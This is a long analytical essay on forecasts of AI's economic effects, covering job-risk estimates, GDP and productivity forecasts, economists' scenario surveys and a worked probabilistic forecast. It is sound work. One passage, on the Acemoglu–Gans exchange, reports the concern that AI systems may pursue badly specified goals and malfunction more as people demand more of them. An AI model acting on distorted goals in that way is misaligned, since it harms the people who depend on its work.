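The 70% cut-off exaggerates the difference between the two results. Suppose an occupation has ten workers and a risk rating of 98%, so all ten jobs count as high-risk. Suppose rating each job separately then shows that three workers do solitary, routine work with a 90% risk, and the other seven have a 50% risk. The average risk falls from 98% to 62%, but the number of high-risk jobs falls from ten to three.

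In 2017, the consultancy PwC applied a different algorithm to the same survey of workers and put 38% of American jobs at high risk by the early 2030s. Neither this estimate nor the earlier 9% deserves much confidence, since they differ so widely despite using the same survey.

### Output in 2030

PwC also forecast in 2017 that AI would make world GDP 14% higher in 2030 than it would otherwise be. A year later the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of another consultancy, forecast a gain of about 16%, or 1.2 percentage points a year. McKinsey allowed for slow adoption, expecting AI's contribution to growth to be at least three times as large by 2030 as in the first five years.

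Both forecasts now look far too high. Suppose, generously, that AI has raised world output by 1% by the end of 2026. It would then have to add about 3.1 percentage points to growth in each of the next four years to reach PwC's figure, and about 3.5 points to reach McKinsey's. The world economy normally grows by around 3% a year, so AI would have to double that rate almost immediately.

These forecasts were too high even though AI improved faster than the forecasters expected. In 2023, for example, McKinsey moved its estimate of the earliest year in which machines might match a typical person at understanding language from 2027 to 2023. A forecaster in 2018 who had known about today's models would probably have predicted an even larger gain by now, and missed by more.

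In 2017, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson asked why productivity was growing so slowly while AI was improving so fast. They considered four explanations: the hopes for AI were false, the statistics missed the gains, a few firms captured the gains at others' expense, or the gains needed time. They favoured the last and later developed it into the J-curve. Robert Gordon of Northwestern University doubted that digital technology would ever match great inventions such as electricity and indoor plumbing.

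Brynjolfsson and Gordon made a bet, which is rare in this debate. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity in US private businesses outside farming grows by more than 1.8% a year on average from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. The bet has three years left. He could win it for reasons other than AI, since Carollo and colleagues trace the recent pickup in productivity mainly to causes that predate generative AI.

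### Forecasts after ChatGPT

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, Goldman Sachs forecast that generative AI could raise world GDP by 7% over ten years. It also estimated that AI could automate work equal to 300 million full-time jobs, which headlines often reported as 300 million lost jobs. The bank's economists assumed that AI could do tasks up to level 4 on an official seven-point scale of difficulty. The ten-year period starts only once adoption is widespread, so the forecast has no fixed end date.

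In June, McKinsey estimated that generative AI would add 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth until 2040. In 2024, Acemoglu published a small estimate, and Aghion and Bunel used the same formula to produce a large one. Agenda Digitale's *AI a favore dei lavoratori, non contro* describes Acemoglu's paper as an answer to the euphoria of Goldman's 7% estimate.

In November 2024 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, forecast 0.25 to 0.6 points a year for American TFP, which fell between them. By January 2026 its economist Matthias Schief was forecasting 0.3 to 0.9 points, according to *AI로 향후 10년간 노동생산성 연 1.8%P 상승* (권, 2026), a Korean report from the American economists' annual meeting. Arnon's forecast for the Penn Wharton Budget Model came out between the two OECD forecasts.

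| Forecast | Method | Horizon | Number | AI capability assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Algorithm trained on 70 labelled occupations | Perhaps 10–20 years | 47% of US jobs at high risk | Machine learning that still struggles with creative and social work |
| Arntz and colleagues, 2016 | The same risks, applied to individual workers' tasks | None given | 9% of US jobs at high risk | As in 2013 |
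| PwC, 2017 | Worker survey with a new algorithm | Early 2030s | 38% of US jobs at high risk | Improved versions of the AI and robots of 2017 |
| PwC, 2017 | Model of the whole economy | 2030 | World GDP 14% higher | The same |
| McKinsey, 2018 | Simulation of adoption by firms | 2030 | World GDP about 16% higher | Five kinds of AI, including vision and language |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | Exposed tasks, converted to output | Ten years after wide adoption | World GDP 7% higher | Generative AI that does tasks of middling difficulty |
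| McKinsey, 2023 | Estimated dates for machines to match people at 18 abilities | 2040 | 0.1–0.6 points a year on labour productivity | Generative AI that matches people at more abilities over time |
| Acemoglu, 2024 | Four-factor product | Ten years | US TFP 0.66% higher | Close to the models of 2023 |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | Four-factor product | Ten years | TFP 6.8% higher | Similar AI with wider reach |
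| OECD, 2024 | Task savings, added up by industry | Ten years | 0.25–0.6 points a year on US TFP | Generative AI, with wider abilities in some scenarios |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | Task savings with an adoption curve | To 2075 | US TFP 1.5% higher by 2035 | Tasks rated in 2023, with savings that grow |

It is too early to score the forecasts made since 2023, because estimates of American productivity growth in 2025 still differ. According to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*, Brynjolfsson put growth at about 2.7% and concluded that the economy was entering the rising part of the J-curve. He co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI. Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)* gives an estimate of 1.9%.

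Much of the gap may come from the GDP figure for a single quarter. Brynjolfsson's calculation used an annual growth rate of 3.7% for the last three months of 2025, but the official figure, published on 20 February 2026, was 1.4%. The lower rate reduces output at the end of the year by about 0.6%. If his 2.7% figure covers growth from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025, this correction alone would lower it to about 2.1%.

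They also used different baselines. Brynjolfsson compared 2025 with the previous decade's average of 1.4%, while Mint used a long-run average of about 2%. Growth of 1.9% looks like a pickup compared with 1.4%, but slightly disappointing compared with 2%.

The two estimates for 2025 differ by 0.8 percentage points, more than ten times the annual TFP gain that Acemoglu predicts. National figures for one year therefore can't show whether his forecast or the OECD's is more accurate. The small effects that Carollo and colleagues find are consistent with Acemoglu's forecast, but also with Arnon's, which expected AI to add just 0.01 points in 2025, and with Goldman's, because its ten-year period may not have started.

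### What economists changed their minds about

Economists' view of which workers are exposed has nearly reversed. Frey and Osborne found the highest risk in jobs with low pay and little required education. In 2023, McKinsey found that generative AI would affect highly educated workers most. At the January 2026 meeting, Lawrence Schmidt of MIT similarly predicted that AI would shift demand towards less educated, lower-paid workers, and towards male-dominated occupations.

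The range of growth forecasts has widened too, mostly at the top. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, argue that growth above 10% is extremely unlikely within 10–15 years. Yet they accept that AI's abilities are exploding, and their baseline is growth of 4–5%. Ten years of 4.5% growth would leave output 27% higher than ten years of 2% growth. That gain is about 18 times the roughly 1.5% that Acemoglu, the best-known sceptic, forecasts over a decade, even though Moll and Imas are also sceptical about explosive growth.

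Moll and Imas are answering people in the industry, such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote that growth could be 30% a year or more in the coming decade. They also cite Sholto Douglas's advice to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which they read as growth of 100% a year. That reading may be too literal, because Douglas didn't say how many doublings he expected. One doubling over the whole decade takes growth of 7.2% a year, two take 15% and three take 23%.

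Other economists are much more doubtful. Goldin, in *Del auge de la IA al colapso económico*, calls the industry's growth forecasts an illusion. He also points to risks that most models omit. For example, AI might help people live longer without curing dementia, so a growing share of workers would have to care for the old. A collapse in AI investment could also cause a recession. These are reasonable objections to a forecast of 10–15% growth, but they don't rule out growth of 4%.

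Concern about AI spread further among economists in 2026. In April, economists who had long doubted that AI was affecting jobs were starting to take future disruption seriously, according to Chivers (2026), in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*. On 13 July, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed a statement warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026).

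An economist can sign the statement without forecasting rapid growth, because a transformation could be unlikely but still possible, and it would require years of preparation. Acemoglu signed, and he still expects a gain of about 1.5%. Suppose someone gives a 95% chance to a gain of 1.5% and a 5% chance to a doubling of output. The most likely outcome is 1.5%, but the probability-weighted average is 6.4%, and nearly all the reason to prepare comes from the unlikely case.

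More economists now seem to take the unlikely case seriously, judging by a 2026 conference at Brown University in honour of the Nobel laureate Peter Howitt. HeadTopics' *Economistas revisan proyecciones de crecimiento por inteligencia artificial*, an unsigned summary in Spanish, reports that scepticism had fallen sharply since November 2025. It says most economists who study the subject now consider "exponential" growth, probably meaning accelerating growth, feasible.

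Chad Jones, who had recently joined Anthropic, presented the most useful numbers. In his moderate simulation, American growth rises from 2.1% in 2020 to 3.2% in 2050 and 4.8% in 2075. Income per person in 2050 is only 15% above its old trend, and growth doesn't explode until about 2150. In the slow version of his model with Tonetti, growth reached only 2.5% in 2075. That version was already close to its tipping point, so a modest change in the assumed pace of automation could explain the difference.

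Models in which growth explodes are not new, but more economists now seem to consider their assumption that AI matches people at most work realistic enough to study. HeadTopics is weak evidence of this increase, but Moll and Imas's baseline also suggests it.

### Acemoglu keeps his number

Acemoglu's forecast has changed little since 2024. In *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that in June 2026 Acemoglu put the ten-year TFP gain at 0.55% and the rise in GDP at 1–1.5%. Acemoglu defended the forecast in an essay for *People & Technology* (2026), the first issue of Microsoft AI's magazine The Humanist Review. Suleyman summarised the essay on X in October, ANI reported.

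Acemoglu forecasts in his essay that AI will replace about 5% of what people do within ten years. He expects AI to be able to automate simple office and thinking tasks by the end of the 2020s. These tasks make up about 20% of American work, and he expects firms to automate about a quarter of them within the ten years. Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’* quotes him calling the 5% "no more than a guesstimate". He grants that models have improved much faster than he and many others expected, but he has seen few applications that firms can easily adopt and that change how they produce things.

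If better models raise the share of work exposed to AI, the share of that work that firms automate has to fall for Acemoglu's estimate to stay at 5%. With 40% of work exposed, for instance, firms would automate only an eighth of it. That is possible, but his evidence for slow adoption is much the same as in 2024, so his estimate should probably have risen.

He also explains the quarter differently in the essay than in his 2024 paper. In the paper, it was the share of exposed work that firms could profitably automate, taken from the study of computer vision. In the essay, he bases it on how slowly electricity, computers and computer vision spread. Cheaper AI will shrink the obstacle if it is cost, but if adoption just takes time, much of the remaining three quarters may come in the following decade, and a small gain by 2034 would be a poor guide to the gain by 2044.

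Acemoglu's best example of slow progress is speech recognition, which he has relied on since injuring his arms in 1997. The Dragon program was already about 95% accurate then. Its makers sold the company in 2000 to a firm that soon went bankrupt, and later owners turned to hospitals and businesses. He finds today's software for personal computers only slightly better. Dragon now advertises 99% accuracy, but that still leaves users with a lot of checking. If errors are independent, a 200-word email has only a 13% chance of being error-free.

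The example shows that decades can pass before a good technology leads to a good product. It is a weaker guide to AI, because Dragon's fate depended on the misfortunes of a few companies, while thousands of firms are now building products on competing models.

Acemoglu attaches a condition to his number that is more important for a forecaster. He told Lichtenberg that very large productivity gains from automation would require something close to AGI, which he doubts is near. Erdil and Besiroglu would agree that such gains would require it. The two sides disagree mostly about which AI systems will exist in ten years, and much less about what those systems would do to output.

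In October 2026 Acemoglu posted seven questions about AI on X, and the economist Joshua Gans answered them. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) reprints the first exchange. In it, Acemoglu suggests that AI companies may be building "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence, meaning systems that pursue badly specified goals and become more likely to malfunction as people demand more of them. He would confine AI to safe uses. Gans replies that a system can be both superintelligent and distorted. He also thinks such restrictions would have prevented most of today's uses of AI, and would rather deal with problems as they appear, as society does with people's own flaws.

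Neither Acemoglu nor Gans puts a number on this, but their answers imply different forecasts. If AI becomes less reliable as tasks get harder, the share of work that firms can profitably hand over stays small, and Acemoglu's restrictions would lower it further. If Gans is right that firms can learn to manage flawed systems, adoption can grow faster than reliability. Gans has the better argument about capability, since odd goals hardly make a system that proves famous conjectures less capable. Acemoglu's worry still matters for work in which one malfunction costs more than months of savings.

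### Mistakes that keep coming back

Forecasters have repeatedly based predictions about future AI on the AI of their own time. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) gives several examples. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come in 20 years and extrapolated from their answers, which put human-level AI a century or more away. This method assumes steady progress, so if experts say the field has covered a tenth of the distance in 20 years, it predicts that the rest will take another 180.

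Frey and Osborne wrote that computers do best where people can specify a problem and measure success. Erdil treats this as the same mistake, which is a little unfair because Frey and Osborne also argued that machine learning was carrying computers beyond routine work. Later in the 2010s, economists including Gans described AI as a technology that makes prediction cheaper. That description fit the systems of the day but gave readers little reason to expect programs that write essays or software. In 2016, the researcher Andrew Ng published a list of AI's abilities that included neither programming nor mathematics.

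Erdil recommends starting from how hard a task is in principle, using the human brain as a guide. He roughly estimates that developers already have as much computing power as a brain needs to learn and work, and mainly lack an equally good algorithm. Evolution found the brain's algorithm using at most 10⁴⁵ operations. If AI developers have used up to 10³⁰ so far, they would reach that limit after 15 more tenfold increases, and Erdil expects three by 2030. If each increase is equally likely to produce the algorithm, the chance of finding it by 2030 is 3/15, or 20%. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then says the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can also make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

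The 10% is little more than a guess, because nothing supports giving each tenfold increase the same chance. Erdil's reasoning about the order in which tasks would be automated has held up better. In March 2025 he argued that scientific reasoning would be relatively easy to automate, although the 2023 exposure ratings had treated it as a source of protection. The mathematical results of 2026 support his argument.

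Better forecasts of capability won't by themselves produce better forecasts of output. PwC's and McKinsey's errors came from the later steps. One of those steps, adoption, can even lower productivity at first. Kristina McElheran of the University of Toronto reported in January 2026 that productivity fell by about 1.3% in the short term at American manufacturers that used AI heavily. Sales, jobs and productivity later improved at the firms that got through it, so measuring the effect in the first year would have shown a loss instead of a gain.

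Another recurring mistake is to assume that every job exposed to AI will be lost. Business Today's *Don't be taken by the hype* (2025) cites a warning from the International Monetary Fund that AI could affect nearly 40% of jobs, a figure that includes jobs AI would make more productive. Radiologists' work is exposed to AI, and in 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them because AI would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. But Acemoglu notes that hospitals need more radiologists than before. For example, if AI cut the time per scan by 30% and doctors ordered 50% more scans, the work for radiologists would rise by 5% (0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05).

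Some forecasts are hard to get wrong. Acemoglu said in 2025 that he expected no current occupation to disappear within five or ten years. The economist James Bessen found that of the about 270 occupations in the 1950 American census, automation had eliminated only elevator operator by 2010. An occupation can lose 90% of its workers and still exist, so Acemoglu's forecast could come true even if AI caused mass unemployment.

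Other forecasts lack a date, a measure or both. *We Must Act Now* gives neither. In May 2026, Suleyman predicted that AI would reach human level in most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months, according to Inc. Russia. That period ends in November 2027, but he named no test for human-level performance. Elon Musk's forecast is easier to check. He expects American growth to exceed 4% in 2027, according to Goldin, and the first official figures in early 2028 should show whether he was right.

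If a forecast has no date or measure, people can go on disagreeing about it whatever happens. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes over AI's future rest largely on beliefs about history rather than on technical facts. In one of their examples, the historian Henry Adams, starting from the growth of coal production, predicted in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Because he gave a date, readers can tell that his forecast was wrong.

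The best recent example is a bet on whether American GDP per person, adjusted for inflation, will rise by at least 15% in one year by the end of 2033. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* reports that the economist Arnold Kling interpreted the odds as four to one against, which implies a chance of about 20%. The rise is measured from the previous peak. If GDP per person fell by 12% and then grew by 15%, it would be only 1.2% above its old peak (0.88 × 1.15 = 1.012), so the recovery wouldn't count.

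## State the forecast so that it can be used and scored

The bet on 15% growth has a measure, a threshold and a date, so readers will know who won, but they may not learn why. If growth stays low, the optimist may have overestimated either how capable AI would become or how much capable AI would raise growth. A forecaster can separate these mistakes by giving a probability for each level of AI capability and a growth forecast conditional on each level.

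### What economists expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of forecast, collected in a survey between October 2025 and February 2026. The forecasts came from economists, AI experts (people who work at AI companies or on AI policy), superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting contests) and members of the general public. The survey described three scenarios for which tasks AI could do as cheaply and reliably as people by the end of 2030, whether or not anyone used it for those tasks.

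| Scenario | What AI can do by the end of 2030 | Economists' average probability | Yearly growth, 2025–2029 | Yearly growth, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day | 38.6% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | Nearly all freelance programming jobs that take five days; robots wash dishes as fast as people | 47.4% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Rapid | Most mental and physical tasks, better than people; robots can help in any home or factory | 14.0% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
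| Overall forecast | | | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The growth figures are the economists' median forecasts for American GDP. Karger and colleagues compared the overall median, 2.5%, with nine official and private forecasts. It is higher than eight of them, which range from 1.9% to 2.1%.

The 3.3% forecast is less modest than it looks because it includes the years before AI reaches the level the scenario describes. If growth stayed at 2.4% for the first three years, it would have to exceed 4.6% in the last two to average 3.3% over the five. The 3.5% forecast for 2045–2049 is harder to explain this way, since firms would have had 15 years to use AI that outperforms people at most tasks. AI experts expected 5.3% in the same scenario.

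The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, lists the economists' reasons, which included slow and uneven adoption, shortages of energy and chips, ageing populations and trade wars. Some doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. The economists were also very unsure, with a typical 80% range of 1% to 7% for growth in the late 2040s if AI progress is rapid.

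These results come from a small and unusual group. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and only 147 (3%) finished the survey. After checks, 121 remained, including 69 economists, only two of whom came from a group of especially well-known economists. Karger and colleagues weighted the economists' answers by experience and continent to match the people they had invited, but this can't correct for differences in opinion. Economists who consider AI forecasts a waste of time probably wouldn't finish a survey that took eight hours on average.

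### Whether experts disagree about AI or about its effects

The economist Tom Cunningham compared published forecasts of AI's effect on growth and concluded, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics" (*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, 2025, quoted by Karger and colleagues). The forecasts include Goldman Sachs's 1.5 extra percentage points of growth a year and a 2023 estimate of 2.8 points by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and a co-author.

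Karger and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They split the variance in the economists' forecasts of growth to 2030 by source. Disagreement about growth within a given scenario accounted for 16.1%, while disagreement about the scenarios' probabilities accounted for only 0.3%. Nearly all the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty.

Arithmetic explains most of this result. The middle half of the economists gave the rapid scenario a probability between 6.7% and 20%. They expected growth in that scenario to be about one percentage point higher than in the others, so raising the probability from 6.7% to 20% raises the overall forecast by about 0.13 percentage points. Their forecasts of growth within the rapid scenario differed much more, with the middle half between 2.9% and 4.5%.

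The same arithmetic gives a different answer for people who expect enormous effects. Suppose two forecasters agree that rapid AI progress would add 13 points to growth, but one gives it a 14% chance and the other 50%. Their expected growth rates differ by 4.7 points, entirely because they disagree about how likely rapid progress is. Cunningham's description is therefore probably a better fit for the public debate, in which Acemoglu and his critics mostly disagree about which systems will exist. The finding of Karger and colleagues fits their panel, including its AI experts, few of whom expected explosive growth.

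The survey may also exaggerate how much economists disagree about AI's effects. Two economists who both assume "rapid" progress could imagine quite different AI systems, and the calculation would count the resulting difference in their growth forecasts as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this problem is small because the written explanations mostly described similar systems.

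### Three scenarios without probabilities

Anthropic's scenarios for 2030 show what would follow from a given level of AI, but not how likely that level is. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) explains the task-based model behind them. The model has an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and its results depend mainly on four inputs.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
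|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI could affect (14% in mid-2026) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI (10% in mid-2026) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on work done with AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of this work AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| **Results, compared with no AI** | | | |
| TFP | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Capital stock | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |

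A reader can closely approximate the TFP results by hand. In the substantial scenario, people do 0.30 × 0.40 = 12% of work with AI. Multiplying this by the logarithm of the productivity gain (0.45) and labour's 60% share of income gives 3.2%, close to the model's 3.1%.

Most of the remaining GDP gain comes from extra investment, so it depends on how readily investors supply capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that investors will supply more than past saving rates would suggest, because data centres are quick to build and investors worldwide can pay for them. If the supply of capital were a third as responsive, the gain in the extreme scenario would fall from 32.4% to 21.3%. If investors supplied unlimited capital at today's rate of return, the gain would rise to 43.3%.

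Even in the extreme scenario, faster innovation from AI raises the economy's stock of ideas by only 0.61% by 2030, because physical work still holds research back and new ideas accumulate slowly. Korinek and colleagues say this is probably too low, since the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. The extreme scenario also probably requires AI to improve itself repeatedly, but the model doesn't show how that would come about. In the interactive version, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the user enters the resulting capability directly.

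The model also omits recessions, financial crises, government responses, catastrophes and rapid progress in robotics. Some economists who reviewed a draft considered the extreme scenario more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects that were already visible. More than one reviewer thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

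Korinek and colleagues say the scenarios are not predictions and give them no probabilities. Financial Express still chose the largest figure for its headline, "$44 trillion US economy by 2030?", which a hurried reader could mistake for Anthropic's forecast. The figure is for the start of 2030, so the economy would have just over three years to reach it. Anthropic published the study and sells the technology it describes, so it has an interest in people expecting large effects. But the assumptions are public, and anyone who finds them too generous can enter different ones.

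Nobody can check a gain of 8.3% over an economy without AI, because that economy doesn't exist. A forecaster has to turn the gain into a level of GDP that official statistics will report. In the model, GDP grows 12.7% between 2024 and the start of 2030 without AI, 14.5% in the modest scenario, 22.1% in the substantial one and 49.3% in the extreme one. An ordinary recession could easily hide the 1.8-point difference between the first two.

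### A forecast from start to finish

The following example forecasts the average yearly growth of US GDP, adjusted for inflation, from the last quarter of 2026 to the last quarter of 2030. It will be scored against the official figures available on 31 March 2031.

1. Choose the scenarios. This example uses the three from the economists' survey.
2. Give each a probability. Here they are 20% for slow, 50% for moderate and 30% for rapid. The economists' 38.6% for slow now looks too high, because AI can already do many programming jobs that take a person a day, and four years remain.
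3. For each scenario, divide 100% among several ranges of growth.
4. Multiply each of these percentages by the scenario's probability, then add across the scenarios.

| Average yearly growth | If slow (20%) | If moderate (50%) | If rapid (30%) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 10% | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| 1–2% | 45% | 25% | 15% | 26% |
| 2–3% | 40% | 40% | 25% | 35.5% |
| 3–5% | 5% | 25% | 30% | 22.5% |
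| 5–10% | 0% | 5% | 20% | 8.5% |
| Above 10% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 1.5% |

For growth of 3–5%, for example, the combined probability is 0.2 × 5% + 0.5 × 25% + 0.3 × 30% = 22.5%.

The percentages within each scenario are judgements. The medians are close to the economists', but the rapid scenario has a longer upper tail than theirs because growth in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario averages about 10% a year from mid-2026. The slow scenario has the highest chance of growth below 1%, since disappointing AI could end the investment boom.

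If outcomes are spread evenly within each range, the forecast has a median of 2.5% and an 80% range from 1.2% to 5.0%. There is a 10% chance of growth above 5% and a 1.5% chance of growth above 10%. The forecaster should publish these tail probabilities with the median, because a government that saw only the median would have no reason to prepare for unusual growth.

Averaging the scenarios' medians, weighted by their probabilities, can give a misleading forecast when the scenarios are far apart. Suppose someone gives Anthropic's modest scenario a 55% chance, the substantial one 35% and the extreme one 10%. The weighted average of the three GDP gains is 7.0%, which looks like a forecast of substantial change, although the modest gain of 1.6% is more likely than not. The method happens to work with the economists' numbers, where the weighted average is 2.5%, the same as their overall forecast.

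Means can be averaged in this way, but medians can't, and the two differ when a distribution has a long upper tail. In the worked forecast, the rapid scenario has a median of 3.3% but a mean of about 4.1%. For all scenarios combined, the mean is about 3.0%, half a point above the median. A finance ministry estimating its average tax revenue needs the mean, while someone betting on whether growth will exceed a given number needs the median.

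### Test the probabilities against people who disagree

The 30% for rapid progress is the easiest number to dispute. The median economist gave it 10% in the main survey and 20% in a related panel polled in February 2026. Both polls came before AI's mathematical results of the autumn. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's 35–65% chance of AI that beats top experts before 2028 might give the rapid scenario 80% by the end of 2030.

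One reason to stay below 80% is that the AI Futures Project's milestone covers work on a computer, while the rapid scenario also requires robots that can work almost anywhere at a reasonable cost. Another is that the project's dates move a lot. As recently as February, its researchers expected AGI between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). Not everyone who expects fast progress agrees with the new dates, either. TheZvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time* puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

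A forecaster can also check how much the disagreement matters. The next table varies the probability of rapid progress, then its effects. In the "much faster" rows, the six ranges of growth have probabilities of 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 30% under the rapid scenario, which gives median growth of 6.7%.

| Chance of rapid progress | Growth if progress is rapid | Median forecast | Chance of growth above 5% | Chance of growth above 10% |
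|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% (the economists' figure) | As in the worked forecast | 2.3% | 6% | 0.7% |
| 30% | As in the worked forecast | 2.5% | 10% | 1.5% |
| 80% | As in the worked forecast | 3.0% | 21% | 4% |
| 30% | Much faster | 2.7% | 21% | 9% |
| 80% | Much faster | 4.9% | 49% | 24% |

Raising the probability of rapid progress from 14% to 80% adds only 0.7 percentage points to the median growth forecast but more than triples the chance of growth above 5%. Anyone who predicts 5% growth as the most likely outcome therefore has to defend both the belief that rapid progress is likely and the belief that it has much larger effects than economists expect.

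Once the official figures are out, a simple way to score each forecast is by the probability it gave to the range that occurred. If growth is 4%, the worked forecast scores 22.5% and the version with the economists' probabilities scores 18%, a difference too small to show which method was better. If growth is above 10%, the boldest version scores 24% and the worked forecast 1.5%, a ratio of 16 to 1.

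The scenario probabilities should be scored too. The forecaster should name now the person or panel who will decide in 2031 which scenario came closest. Otherwise, a forecaster whose growth forecast fails can always say that AI turned out less capable than the scenario assumed.

### What to claim for each horizon

For the next one to two years, forecasters can say more about AI than about its effect on output. They can reasonably expect AI to complete longer tasks and more firms to use it. GDP will be little help in telling which scenario is under way, because Korinek and colleagues' scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. Until then, growth probably depends more on the business cycle and data-centre construction than on productivity gains from AI, so a strong year or a recession would be only weak evidence about whether a transformation is under way.

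For 2030, a full distribution like the one above is reasonable. It supports the claim that growth will probably stay within the range of recent decades, but that the chance of much faster growth is too large to ignore. It doesn't support a single figure for AI's contribution, since that would also require knowing how the economy would have grown without AI.

Forecasts beyond 2030 should be conditional. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because their model has no advanced robots. The economists' 80% range for annual growth in the late 2040s is wide, at 1–7%. After 25 years, an economy would be 28% larger at the low rate and 5.4 times as large at the high one. Forecasters could make a claim about 2045 more useful by naming the condition that matters most, such as robots being able to do most building and care work by 2035, and giving one range of growth if it is met and another if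 it isn't.

### Indicators that should change the forecast

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) traces the spread of published forecasts, from 0.1% to 30% extra growth a year, to three assumptions whose predictions people can already test. But a test is only fair if the forecaster chooses it before seeing the result. Forecasters can take their tests from the economists' survey, which asked for the values of several indicators in each scenario.

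| Indicator | Starting point | 2030 if slow | 2030 if moderate | 2030 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work hours assisted by generative AI | 3.35% (2024) | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% |
| AI's share of American electricity use | 1% (2024) | 2.3% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Yearly growth of labour productivity | 1.9% (2025) | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Labour's share of income | 55.5% (2025) | 55.0% | 54.0% | 52.0% |

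The first two indicators are about three times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one, so they should distinguish the scenarios sooner than productivity can. Electricity is the less reliable of the two, because more efficient chips could hold it down even as AI does more work.

Suppose a forecaster decides today to check at the end of 2028 whether AI assists more than 15% of work hours. The forecaster gives this a 5% chance in the slow scenario, 20% in the moderate one and 50% in the rapid one. If it happens, the updated probability of each scenario is proportional to its old probability times that chance:

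- slow: 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01
- moderate: 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10
- rapid: 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15

Dividing each by their total of 0.26 gives 4%, 38% and 58%. The chance of growth above 5% rises from 10% to 16%. If AI assists fewer hours than that, the probability of the rapid scenario falls to 20% and the chance of growth above 5% falls to 8%. These calculations leave the growth ranges within each scenario unchanged, though AI use at that level would also be a reason to raise them.

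The forecast needs separate indicators for capability, taken from the scenario descriptions. Two examples are whether, by the end of 2028, AI can do nearly all five-day freelance programming jobs for less than a person charges, and whether one type of robot can do useful work in a home it has never seen. If AI passes the programming test but the robot fails, the forecaster should move probability from the slow scenario to the moderate one and be more cautious about the rapid one.

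Real interest rates can also serve as an indicator, because they tend to rise when people expect to be much richer. Suppose investors see a 20% chance that within ten years they will be so rich that an extra $100 hardly matters. A bond that pays $100 in ten years is then worth about 80% as much to them as before, so its yearly return has to rise by about 2.2 percentage points (ln(1/0.8)/10 = 0.022). The rise would be 6.9 points for a 50% chance and 0.5 points for a 5% chance.

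The yield on ten-year inflation-protected government bonds is a useful test of whether investors think explosive growth is likely, but a poor test of whether they see a small chance of it. Government borrowing and data-centre investment can easily move the yield by half a percentage point. People who expect AI to take their jobs may also save more, which would lower the yield. So the mild rise in real rates that Stanford's lab has recorded is weak evidence that investors expect explosive growth, while a rise of three or four points with no other obvious cause would be strong evidence.

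### GDP is not welfare

A GDP forecast can be right and still mislead the people who use it. If someone gets free advice from a chatbot instead of paying a lawyer $300, measured spending falls by $300 even if the advice is just as good. GDP also leaves out most of the value of AI that people use at home.

GDP also doesn't show who receives the income. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, income from capital is 81% higher than it would be without AI, while total income from work is only 0.5% higher. Pay in office and professional jobs is 11.5% lower, and 17.9% of the people in those occupations are unemployed. Keeping these workers' total income where it would be without AI would take transfers of about 9% of GDP, roughly as much as Social Security and Medicare combined, the main American programmes for the elderly.

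The economists in the survey expected a similar but smaller gap. If AI progress is rapid, their growth forecasts imply an American economy 25% larger in 2050 than in their overall forecast. They expect the median household's income to be only 7% higher, at $100,000 instead of about $93,200, and average life satisfaction to be slightly lower, at 6.5 out of 10 instead of 6.7. A forecaster advising on taxes or benefits should therefore forecast median household income, with its own range and date, as well as GDP.
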